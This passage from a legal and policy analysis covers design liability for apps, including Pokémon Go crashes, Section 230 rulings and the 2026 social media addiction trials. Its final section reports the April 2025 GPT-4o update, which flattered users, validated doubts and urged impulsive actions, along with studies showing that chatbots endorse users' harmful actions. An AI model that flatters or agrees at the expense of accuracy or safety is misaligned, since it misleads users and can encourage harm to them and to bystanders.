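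That interval is wide. If it is a weekly rate, its upper end means about nine extra deaths a week, on top of an average of 67. If it is a daily rate, the upper end would mean that deaths nearly doubled. An extra 256 deaths in the United States would have been a rise of about 2%, which the researchers could not have detected in either case. Their result also doesn't contradict the Indiana estimate, because that estimate covers crashes, most of which killed nobody.

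*Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (Patel, Worsham and colleagues, 2026) shows why the pattern in the Indiana data matters. The study looked at days when major albums came out, on the theory that more people would be using their phones. For ten albums, there were 139 traffic deaths on release days and 121 on surrounding days, according to HealthDay (2026).

Gaurav Sood reanalyzed the data and agreed that deaths rose on those days but doubted that streaming was the reason. His figures, quoted in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026), show 63 more deaths than expected for an album with 97 million streams and two fewer than expected for one with 313 million. If streaming caused the deaths, the more popular album should generally have had the larger effect. The Pokémon Go result fits the pattern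 expected of a causal effect, because the increase in crashes was larger closer to PokéStops and in the months with more players.

### Niantic's limits on play

Niantic's first measure was a warning, added in August 2016, that required players moving above a certain speed to confirm that they were not driving, according to the release notes from Pokémon GO (2016). A driver could get past it by tapping "I'm a passenger".

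In October, Niantic stopped creatures from appearing to players in vehicles moving faster than 30 mph, according to Android Authority's *Latest Pokémon Go update stops you playing in cars* (2016). PokéStops still worked, so drivers could still collect free balls. On 26 October, a truck driver playing the game killed Keita Noritake, a 9-year-old boy walking home from school in Ichinomiya, Japan. The city government and local police demanded changes. From 7 November, PokéStops no longer worked for players moving above an undisclosed speed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pokemon no-go* (2016).

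This limit applied to passengers too, and some players resented the pressure for it. The city received nine threatening emails, The Japan Times reported in November 2016. Keita's father also wanted Niantic to keep creatures and items off roads and make the game work only below walking speed, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japanese father seeks to stop 'Pokemon Go' deaths*. The speed restriction would have ruined a game about walking, but keeping rewards off roads would have affected players less. *The Geography of Pokémon GO* (2019) similarly proposes not placing game content across a road from the player, so that people on foot have less reason to rush into traffic.

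Nobody appears to have measured the effect of these changes, but Faccio and McConnell's figures allow a rough test of the August message. The last column below shows their estimate of extra crashes divided by the number of players.

| Period in 2016 | Daily players (millions) | Extra crashes a day per 1,000 locations near PokéStops | Extra crashes per 10 million players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–31 July | 24.7 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
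| August | 17.6 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| September–November | 9.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The last column stayed level after July and then rose slightly, whereas it should have fallen if the message had worked well. The drop in the number of players is therefore enough to explain the drop in crashes. The estimates are imprecise and the player counts are not specific to Tippecanoe County, so the message could have had a modest benefit that the data don't show. The data are even less useful for judging the November limit, because they end 23 days after it began.

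The limit probably worked better than the message because it removed the reward instead of asking drivers to ignore it. Niantic added the limit four months after launch, whereas Snap took more than three years to cap the Speed Filter. Niantic's change came six months before the Wisconsin crash, so by then Snap could have seen that a very popular app could withhold rewards at driving speed.

### The property owners' lawsuit

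Property owners also sued Niantic in a federal court in California over the places it chose for the game, because players were trespassing and causing a nuisance. They alleged that the game had turned their properties into "scavenger hunt grounds" and encouraged players to trespass if necessary, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal.

The parties settled, and Judge James Donato approved the terms on 30 August 2019 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Class Action Settlement and Entry of Final Judgment* (2019). For at least three years, Niantic had to:

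- resolve 95% of complaints within 15 days
- remove PokéStops and gyms on or within 40 meters of a single-family home if the owner complained
- try to avoid placing new ones on such properties, and check a sample of new submissions by hand
- limit the hours of play in a public park if the park's administrators asked
- show a reminder to be courteous before group events with more than ten players.

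An independent firm could audit how quickly Niantic handled complaints. The company admitted no fault, and the owners gave up claims for changes to the game but kept claims for money.

Most of these terms changed where and when players could collect rewards, which is more useful than telling people not to trespass. A PokéStop 100 meters from a house gives players no reason to stand on the lawn. The 40-meter distance is slightly too short, though, because players can collect from about 50 meters away. The settlement had no similar terms for PokéStops beside busy roads. PropertyCasualty360's *Pokémon Go! away* (2019) points out that the settlement also left open whether a company is liable for leading players onto private land by placing virtual items there.

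### From 134 crashes to one crash

If a driver had hit somebody near a PokéStop in Tippecanoe County in August 2016 and the victim had sued Niantic, the victim would generally have had to show that the crash more likely than not happened because of the game. In the intersection figures, about 1.5 of every 7.7 crashes near PokéStops after the launch were extra. Given only the place and date, the chance that the game caused the crash would therefore be about 20%. It would pass 50% only if the game had more than doubled the number of crashes there.

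The 20% chance is also an average across very different drivers. The chance is zero for someone whose phone was in the trunk and much higher for someone who was swiping at the moment of impact. Only evidence about the particular driver can show which case applies. In the Ichinomiya case, the driver admitted that he had been occupied with the game, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to The Japan Times (2017). His admission showed what he was doing, which crash statistics could not, but it didn't show how much the game added to the danger on Japan's roads.

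A company could therefore cause 134 crashes without any victim being able to prove that the company caused theirs. This is a gap in negligence law, and a reason for regulators to look at population-level crash data even when no individual claim would succeed.

Such figures can still help a plaintiff with other parts of a case, such as showing how likely the danger was, which matters under the risk-utility test. They also make a witness more believable, because a jury that knows the feature causes crashes in general has less reason to doubt that it caused this one. They are less useful for proving what a company could foresee if they come out years later, as Faccio and McConnell's did. A company that logs its users' speed and location could run a similar comparison much sooner.

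### No comparable study of the Speed Filter

There appears to be no study of this kind on the Speed Filter. The closest research is an Australian project on young drivers' use of social media. In its focus groups, several drivers mentioned the filter in stories about themselves and their friends, according to the Queensland University of Technology. Of the drivers in the accompanying survey who used Snapchat at the wheel, 71% mostly did so at red lights and 3% mostly while moving, The New Daily (2019) reported. These figures don't measure crashes, and Snapchat use at red lights is weak evidence about a filter that rewarded speed.

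The Speed Filter would be much harder to study than Pokémon Go because it worked everywhere, so researchers have no obvious set of roads, like those near PokéStops, to compare with the rest. The filter's removal in June 2021 doesn't help much either, because by Snap's account few people still used it, and the speed cap was already in place. The removal was also gradual, and Snap said it might take a couple of weeks to reach all users (Michigan Public, 2021).

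The introduction of the cap would make a better experiment. Researchers could check whether crashes at over 100 mph then fell more among drivers under 25 than among older drivers, few of whom used Snapchat. They would need the exact date, which Snap has not made public. Crashes at such speeds are also rare, so even a filter that caused several deaths a year might not show up in national figures.

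## Social media cases after Lemmon, from TikTok challenges to the 2026 trials

Since 2021, plaintiffs have relied on *Lemmon* in lawsuits over bullying, sexual assault, mass shootings and depression. Like the parents in that case, they argue that Section 230 does not protect a company when its product's design caused the harm. Appeals courts have usually rejected the argument when the harm came through something another user wrote or did. Claims that an app's design made a young person use it compulsively have done better, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted one.

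### TikTok and the Blackout Challenge

TikTok's software picks the videos on each user's "For You Page" based on factors such as age and past activity. According to a complaint by Tawainna Anderson, the page showed her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which urged viewers to make themselves pass out and post a recording. Nylah tried it and died. Anderson alleged that TikTok already knew its software was recommending the challenge to children and that several had died.

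A trial court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case under Section 230. The Third Circuit revived most of it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Shwartz. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had just held that the First Amendment protects a platform when it compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgment. If the compilation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, she reasoned, it is also its own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only for information that others provide. TikTok made this step easier by conceding that the complaint described the same kind of algorithm as the ones in *NetChoice*. Shwartz limited the ruling to videos that TikTok chose to show. If Nylah had found the video by searching for it, TikTok might have kept its immunity.

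Anderson's claim against TikTok goes well beyond *Lemmon*. The Wisconsin parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other people's speeding snaps, but Anderson blames TikTok for something very similar, putting another user's dangerous idea in front of a child.

EFF, which had agreed with the *Lemmon* ruling, thought this one was wrong. Newspapers can be liable for a defamatory letter to the editor that they choose to print, and EFF argues that Congress passed Section 230 to spare online services that kind of liability. The objection is convincing. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because Prodigy screened its message boards, and Congress responded with Section 230 within nine months. If editorial choices turned users' posts into a company's own speech, services that screen posts would again face more liability than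 services that don't. Even *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024), which agrees with the outcome, doubts Shwartz's reasoning.

Her reasoning could also hurt plaintiffs later. If a recommendation is TikTok's protected speech, TikTok can raise the First Amendment as a defense to the negligence claim. A New York appeals court accepted both defenses in July 2025, when it voted three to two to dismiss four lawsuits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The plaintiffs blamed social media companies for the gunman's addiction and radicalization (Goldman, 2025, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

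Judge Matey agreed with Shwartz that the case should continue, but for a different reason. He relied on an older distinction between publishers, who were liable for whatever they printed, and distributors such as bookstores, who were liable only if they knew or had reason to know what was wrong with the material they carried. On his reading, Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting the challenge videos but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them to children after it learned of the deaths. His approach fits the facts better, since the worst allegation against TikTok is that it knew about the deaths. However, if a complaint is enough to make a company liable, the company has a strong reason to delete any video that draws one, including harmless videos.

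### Facebook's algorithm and the Charleston shooting

Five months later, another federal appeals court reached the opposite result on recommendations. In June 2015, Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, including its pastor, Clementa Pinckney. Pinckney's daughter, M.P., who was there, sued Facebook, alleging that its software promoted divisive posts because they kept people on the site, and that these posts had helped radicalize Roof.

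In the Fourth Circuit case *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), M.P. argued that Meta's algorithm was a defective product, much as the Wisconsin parents had argued about the Speed Filter. Judge Keenan rejected the comparison because M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content over another. Keenan compared this to a newspaper editor putting the stories most likely to sell copies on the front page, and reasoned that a company doing the same job with software is also acting as a publisher.

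Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, agreed with the majority about the ranking of posts but thought Facebook's recommendations to join particular groups were its own speech. Keenan replied that M.P. had never claimed that Facebook recommended a specific hate group to Roof or that he joined one as a result. That reply is hard to reconcile with Keenan's own summary of the complaint, in which the algorithm recommended extremist groups to Roof and he joined them.

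The three approaches would produce different results in the same case. Suppose Facebook puts a racist post at the top of a user's feed, next to a box recommending the group that published it. Under Shwartz's reasoning, both choices are Facebook's own speech. Rushing would allow a claim only over the box. Keenan would protect the ranking but expressly left the box undecided. Rushing's approach has the advantage of protecting the ordinary ranking of posts, but it depends a lot on wording. Facebook also implies that a post is worth reading by putting it first, and it could drop the words "groups you should join" and still show the same groups.

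The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. TikTok abandoned its appeal to the Court in Anderson's case (Goldman, *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*), and the Court declined to hear M.P.'s case in October 2025 (Curley, 2025, *Justices Won't Revive Church Shooting Claims Against Meta*). Whether a company is liable for a recommendation may therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues. These cases concern posts that users wrote, so they do not settle how Section 230 applies to text that a chatbot generates.

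### Yolo's anonymous messages

The court that decided *Lemmon* has since read it narrowly. Yolo was a Snapchat extension that let teenagers post questions and receive anonymous answers. It reached the top of the download charts within a week and eventually had ten million users. The company showed new users notices promising to ban people for inappropriate use and to reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had at most ten employees and, according to the plaintiffs, never kept either promise.

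Carson Bride received many humiliating messages on Yolo and searched the internet for a way to identify the senders. He died by suicide in June 2020. His parents wrote to the company several times and received only an automated reply. His estate and three other teenagers sued, claiming that Yolo had broken its promises and that anonymity made the app unreasonably dangerous for minors.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* (2024), Judge Siler asked where the company's duty came from in each claim and what it would require the company to do. Section 230 bars a claim if the duty comes from the company's role as a publisher, or if the company could meet it only by moderating content. Siler stressed "only" in a footnote. If moderation is one of several ways to comply, the second question does not give the company immunity.

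The claims over Yolo's broken promises survived because the duty came from the promise, as in *Barnes v. Yahoo*. The design claims failed. Siler asked what the harm was "but the harassing and bullying posts of others", and concluded that the plaintiffs were really complaining about a failure to moderate. He distinguished *Lemmon* because the Speed Filter encouraged speeding, while Yolo encouraged people to send messages. He also noted that Yolo, unlike Snap, had not ignored a popular belief that bad behavior would unlock something in the app.

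Speeding and messaging do differ, but Siler did not apply his own footnote to the design claim. Yolo could have removed anonymity without reading any messages. Snap did something close to this when it suspended Yolo's access two days after the lawsuit and later banned anonymous messaging apps from its platform. Siler answered that anonymity is a cornerstone of online speech and not unreasonably dangerous. That may well be right, but it supports finding that the design was not defective, which is a separate question from immunity.

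The promises also remain untested. Yolo stopped paying its lawyers and lost by default, according to Goldman's *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*. Goldman thinks Yolo's statements were never enforceable promises.

### Grindr's matches

Grindr is a dating app for gay and bisexual men that matches users who are near each other. It requires users to be over 18 but does not check their age. In April 2019 a 15-year-old boy in Canada signed up by claiming to be an adult. The app matched him with four men, and he alleges that, over four consecutive days, each of them raped him. Three of the men later received criminal sentences.

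In *Doe v. Grindr Inc.* (2025), Doe's lawyers argued that Grindr's matching feature was defective because it paired children with adults, and that safer designs were feasible. Judge Ikuta disagreed, holding that to meet the alleged duty, Grindr would have to monitor what users provided and stop adults from communicating with minors. In *Lemmon*, by contrast, Snap's duty not to encourage dangerous driving had nothing to do with monitoring users' content.

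Ikuta also rejected the boy's claim that Grindr should have warned him. The Ninth Circuit had allowed such a claim in the *Internet Brands* case, in which the owner of a modeling website allegedly knew that two particular men were using it to find victims. Grindr knew only of a general risk. The boy also relied on Grindr's statement that the app was "designed to create a safe and secure environment", which Ikuta found too general to be a promise.

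Together with Siler's ruling, this creates an awkward incentive for companies to be vague about how they will handle abuse, since they can be sued for breaking a specific promise but not for offering general reassurance.

The Supreme Court's *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (2025) docket records that the Court declined to hear the boy's appeal on 14 October.

### Whether a company could comply without monitoring content

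Siler's question about monitoring can help separate a complaint about a feature from a complaint about moderation, but it does not explain the results of the cases below. In each case, the company could have made the app safer without reading anyone's posts or messages.

| Case | How the harm happened | A change that needs no reading of posts or messages | Did Section 230 bar the design claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
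| Lemmon v. Snap | Driver sped, allegedly for a snap | Stop showing speeds above 35 mph | No |
| Anderson v. TikTok | Child copied a recommended video | Show young children only videos they search for | No |
| Bride v. Yolo | Anonymous users sent abuse | Show the sender's username | Yes |
| Doe v. Grindr | Adults assaulted a child the app had matched them with | Check ages at sign-up | Yes |
| M.P. v. Meta | Man who had seen racist posts killed nine people | Show posts in order of date | Yes |

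Checking ages is a much better candidate than sorting a feed by date for a duty that is independent of publishing. Sorting by date means choosing how to present other people's posts, which Keenan would call publishing even though it doesn't require anyone to read them. A bar can check identity cards without monitoring its customers' conversations. Ikuta treated the problem as one of preventing communication between adults and minors, but an age check would have kept the boy off the app before he could communicate with anyone.

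The results are easier to reconcile if they depend on whether the harm came through another user. The Speed Filter could endanger people in a car even if nobody sent a snap. Yolo's anonymity caused harm only when somebody wrote an abusive message, and Grindr's matching harmed the boy only when an adult abused it. *Anderson* is the exception, because the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own contribution.

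This reading is consistent with footnote 4 of *Lemmon*, but its drawback is that foreseeability matters less under Section 230 than it did to the Georgia Supreme Court in the Maynards' case. A company can foresee what abusive users will do with a feature just as Snap could foresee what drivers would do with its filter.

Later rulings have distinguished more finely between claims. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (2025), plaintiffs sued over posts containing child sexual abuse material. The Ninth Circuit barred their claim that Twitter's search feature had amplified the posts but allowed one over the poor design of its system for reporting them. This distinction is sensible because Twitter can build a working reporting form without deciding in advance what anyone may post, although it must look at a post once somebody reports it.

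Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Meta designed Facebook to encourage hateful posts that incited violence against them in Myanmar. Their claims failed, as M.P.'s had, when a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* on 28 April 2026 that Section 230 barred them.

### Endless scrolling as the defect

Eighteen days earlier, the highest court in Massachusetts had let the state sue Meta over claims that Instagram's design features addict young people. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court ruled Section 230 did not apply because the alleged harm came from the design, not from what people posted.

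Endless scrolling shows why such claims are closer to *Lemmon*. A feed with no end gives the user no natural place to stop, whatever the posts are about, and Meta could add a stopping point without looking at any of them. If a teenager loses sleep because the feed kept going until 3 a.m., the plaintiff doesn't have to blame a particular post.

The content has to be part of the cause, because a feed of dull posts would keep very few teenagers awake, however long it was. Judge Wardlaw reasoned in *Lemmon* that publishing can be one of the causes of an injury without giving the company immunity. That reasoning works well for lost sleep but less well for an eating disorder, because a teenager who spent three hours a day watching cookery videos would probably not have developed one. The more a plaintiff's injury depends on what she saw, the more her claim resembles M.P.'s.

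Framing a claim around addiction therefore does not guarantee that it will survive. The Buffalo plaintiffs also alleged addiction, but they sued over a racist attack, which they had to explain partly through the racist material the gunman had seen.

In the federal cases, the trial judge ruled that Section 230 protected some of the features the plaintiffs challenged but not others. The companies appealed immediately. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit told them to wait until the cases had ended in the trial court and did not decide whether the judge was right, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) counts more than 3,000 lawsuits that could go forward, although other reports give a figure of about 2,400.

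The ruling makes Section 230 less useful for ending a case early. If companies have to wait for a final judgment before appealing, they may win on Section 230 only after paying for the trial it was supposed to prevent.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these claims to reach a verdict in Los Angeles came from a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it damaged her mental health. Snap settled with her in January 2026, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, to face the jury. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth.

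On 25 March the jury found both companies liable, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

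Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta or Google, but if 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion. Many would presumably lose or receive less, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, it explains why the companies are fighting so hard over a single verdict.

Both companies deny the claims. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* reports that Meta has also argued that psychiatrists do not recognize social media addiction as a diagnosis. A plaintiff can prove that she lost sleep and became depressed without giving the cause an official name, so this defense is weaker than it sounds. It does have some force on causation, because without agreed criteria it is harder to tell a teenager who could not stop using Instagram from one who enjoyed using it a lot.

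Some of the verdict's critics also dislike Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) calls it "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating. One reason for caution is that nearly every successful website, and even a newsletter with a good headline, is designed to hold people's attention. If that were enough for liability, companies would hardly know what they may build. Courts could limit the problem by requiring plaintiffs to identify a particular feature and a safer version of it, as the Maynards could with the speed cap.

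### Other verdicts and settlements in 2026

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, Meta lost a trial in New Mexico. It has also faced an order to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). In August it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with a group of states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal ended a federal trial in California at which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify.

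The second Los Angeles trial ended early because the defendants settled. Two plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled at the end of October with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for her mental health problems. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due, according to Kitson's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). TikTok and Google's parent, Alphabet, had already settled.

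Bell (2026) notes in *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* that Evan Spiegel was due to testify in that trial. Snap had settled the Maynards' case 13 days earlier, so it did not have to defend its designs before a jury in either case. The March verdicts plausibly influenced both decisions, although a company may also settle simply to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

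### Proving gradual harm

A crash happens at a specific time, and nobody disputes the injury. The Maynards' lawyers had to prove only what McGee was doing during one drive, and they had a witness who was in the car.

Depression usually cannot be traced to a single moment. It can develop over years, during which a teenager may use several apps, change schools and fall out with friends. Causation can also run the other way, since a teenager who is already unhappy may spend more time on her phone, and a jury cannot observe how she would have fared without Instagram.

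The plaintiff also has to prove an extra causal link. In the Speed Filter cases, the feature allegedly made a driver speed, and how speeding made the crash likely and severe is largely a matter of physics. In a case about endless scrolling, the plaintiff must show both that the feature kept her online longer and that the extra hours made her ill. If a jury thought the first step 70% likely, and the second 60% likely given the first, the chance that both were true would be 42%, and a plaintiff needs more than 50%.

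California law makes causation somewhat easier to prove, because the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause or even the main one. When several apps are involved, the jury still has to divide responsibility among them, and there may be no good way to decide whether Instagram or YouTube did more damage to the same teenager in the same year.

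In the lawsuit over the Charleston shooting, M.P. alleged little to connect Facebook to the attack, and the Fourth Circuit held that her claims would have failed on proximate cause even without Section 230. She alleged that Roof had viewed extremist posts, joined extremist groups and put white supremacist symbols in his profile picture. She did not say how much time he had spent on Facebook or how he had become radicalized there, and by her own account the process had started with a Google search in 2012.

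Plaintiffs who sue over their own use can offer better evidence, because the companies may have recorded that use for years. A company's logs could show when a teenager opened the app, how long she stayed and which notifications brought her back. If her use jumped soon after the company introduced a feature, that would be useful evidence that the feature increased it. An experiment would be better evidence still. A company that gave endless scrolling to a random half of its users could measure how much longer they stayed, with fewer complications than the Pokémon Go researchers faced. Neither kind of evidence would show that the extra hours caused her depression, so she would also need medical records and expert witnesses.

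The companies' argument about intervening causes, however, is weaker than Snap's. Snap could argue that McGee chose to commit a crime that injured a stranger. In a case about compulsive use, the later act is usually the child's own decision to keep scrolling, which the design allegedly caused. The main dispute is therefore likely to be whether something else made the child ill.

Anderson's case against TikTok may be easier to prove than either kind. She can point to a particular video and a single event, and a ten-year-old is much less likely than an adult driver to understand the danger. Matey wrote that Nylah "likely had no idea what she was doing". TikTok's records might show whether Nylah watched the video shortly before she died and whether it came from the For You Page or a search. Under the Third Circuit's ruling, how she came to see the video could also determine whether TikTok is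 immune.

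## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and training on user approval

Snap's programmers wrote the Speed Filter, and someone filmed the challenge video that TikTok allegedly recommended to Nylah Anderson. But a chatbot can encourage a dangerous act even if no one wrote a feature or script to do so. Its developer trains it to produce replies that score well, and if the score depends partly on whether users like a reply, training can favor telling users that their plans are good.

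In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or safety.

### Training on human feedback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how the company makes a new version of ChatGPT:

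1. It starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing.
2. It trains the model further on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models.
3. It gives the model prompts, rates the replies with a set of "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely.

The third step, reinforcement learning, uses reward signals based on such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides which signals to include and how much weight to give each.

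A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user plans to swim across a cold lake alone at night and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. An encouraging reply has an approval rating of 0.8 and a safety rating of 0.3. A cautious reply has 0.5 for approval and 0.9 for safety. If *w* is the weight on approval, each reply scores *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × safety:

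- Encouraging: 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*
- Cautious: 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

The encouraging reply scores higher once *w* exceeds two thirds. At *w* = 0.6, the cautious reply scores 0.66 and the encouraging reply 0.60. At *w* = 0.7, the cautious reply scores 0.62 and the encouraging reply 0.65. A small change in the weight therefore reverses which reply training favors, even though nobody at the company decided how the model should respond about lakes.

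The safety rating also has to reflect the danger. If both replies scored 0.9 for safety, the encouraging one would win at any weight on user approval above zero, so a gap in the safety checks can do as much damage as a badly chosen weight.

Another weakness of approval as a guide to safety is that users mostly give it before they act on the advice. Someone who gets hurt is unlikely to go back and change the rating, and bystanders such as Wentworth Maynard never give one.

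### What went wrong in April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the weights. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged "impulsive actions".

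Besides thumbs ratings, GPT-4o's training used comparisons in which users chose the better of two replies. ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning, which suggests that people can like a model more without it being more capable.

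The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model said this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a somewhat different account. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The difference matters because a company can learn much more from a named defect than from a vague feeling that something is off. Either way, OpenAI knew that its testers had doubts and launched because users liked the model, a decision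 it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them.

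Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model did not become less validating until GPT-5 in August. Lawsuits that cite the April update also have to cover the versions before and after it, because the withdrawn version was fully live for only about three days.

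OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. The second promise is more valuable because it addresses the failed launch decision. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help less because people can be satisfied with a flattering chatbot for months.

In a December 2025 memo to staff, Altman called for "better use of user signals," according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann reads this as a decision to boost engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That may be right, but user signals also include thumbs-down clicks on wrong answers, so the phrase alone doesn't prove it.

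### Time spent, approval and other reasons to agree

A company can train for approval without trying to keep people online longer. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company does not measure success "by time spent or clicks" and cares more about whether users have done what they came to do. It adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

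User approval does not always increase with time spent. A flattering reply may please a user and end the conversation within a minute, while an irritating one may provoke a long argument. A chatbot can also agree too readily for reasons unrelated to either, such as lacking the correct information or following an operator's instruction to be supportive. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. A plaintiff would have to know which cause was responsible to say what the company should have designed differently.

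Some evidence supports OpenAI's statement about time. The company attributes the April failure to ratings, not to a target for minutes of use. ChatGPT also now encourages users to take breaks during long sessions, which a company trying to maximize those minutes would be unlikely to do.

The evidence against OpenAI mostly concerns how often users returned. Four employees told the Times that users in the trial had been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released in April. By then, the company considered the rate at which users returned an important measure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

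None of this shows that OpenAI optimized for time spent, so its statement may well be accurate. But a company that tests several versions and favors the one that brings the most people back is optimizing for return visits, even if return visits are not a reward signal in training. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that people returning shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but people may also return because they enjoy hearing they are right.

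Time spent still deserves separate attention. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, longer daily use correlated with worse outcomes for users, though this doesn't show that longer use caused them.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one example from The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home.

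When they took a clear side, the models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about things like deception, self-harm and irresponsibility. A typical model clearly endorsed or rejected only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it probably endorsed closer to a tenth of the total, which is still a lot when the user is describing something harmful.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Two experiments with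 imagined conflicts, involving 1,605 people, found larger effects on how right people thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of sycophancy alone because it included no neutral chatbot, and some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after a conversation about a personal dispute, and nobody had the chance to do anything dangerous. The results make it more plausible that a chatbot could talk someone into a risky swim, but they don't show how often that would happen.

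In an experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the adviser less, but its agreement influenced their judgment about as much. A label telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore protect them no better than Snap's pop-up warning protected drivers.

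The models are also old now. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they ran the tests between March and August 2025.

### Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

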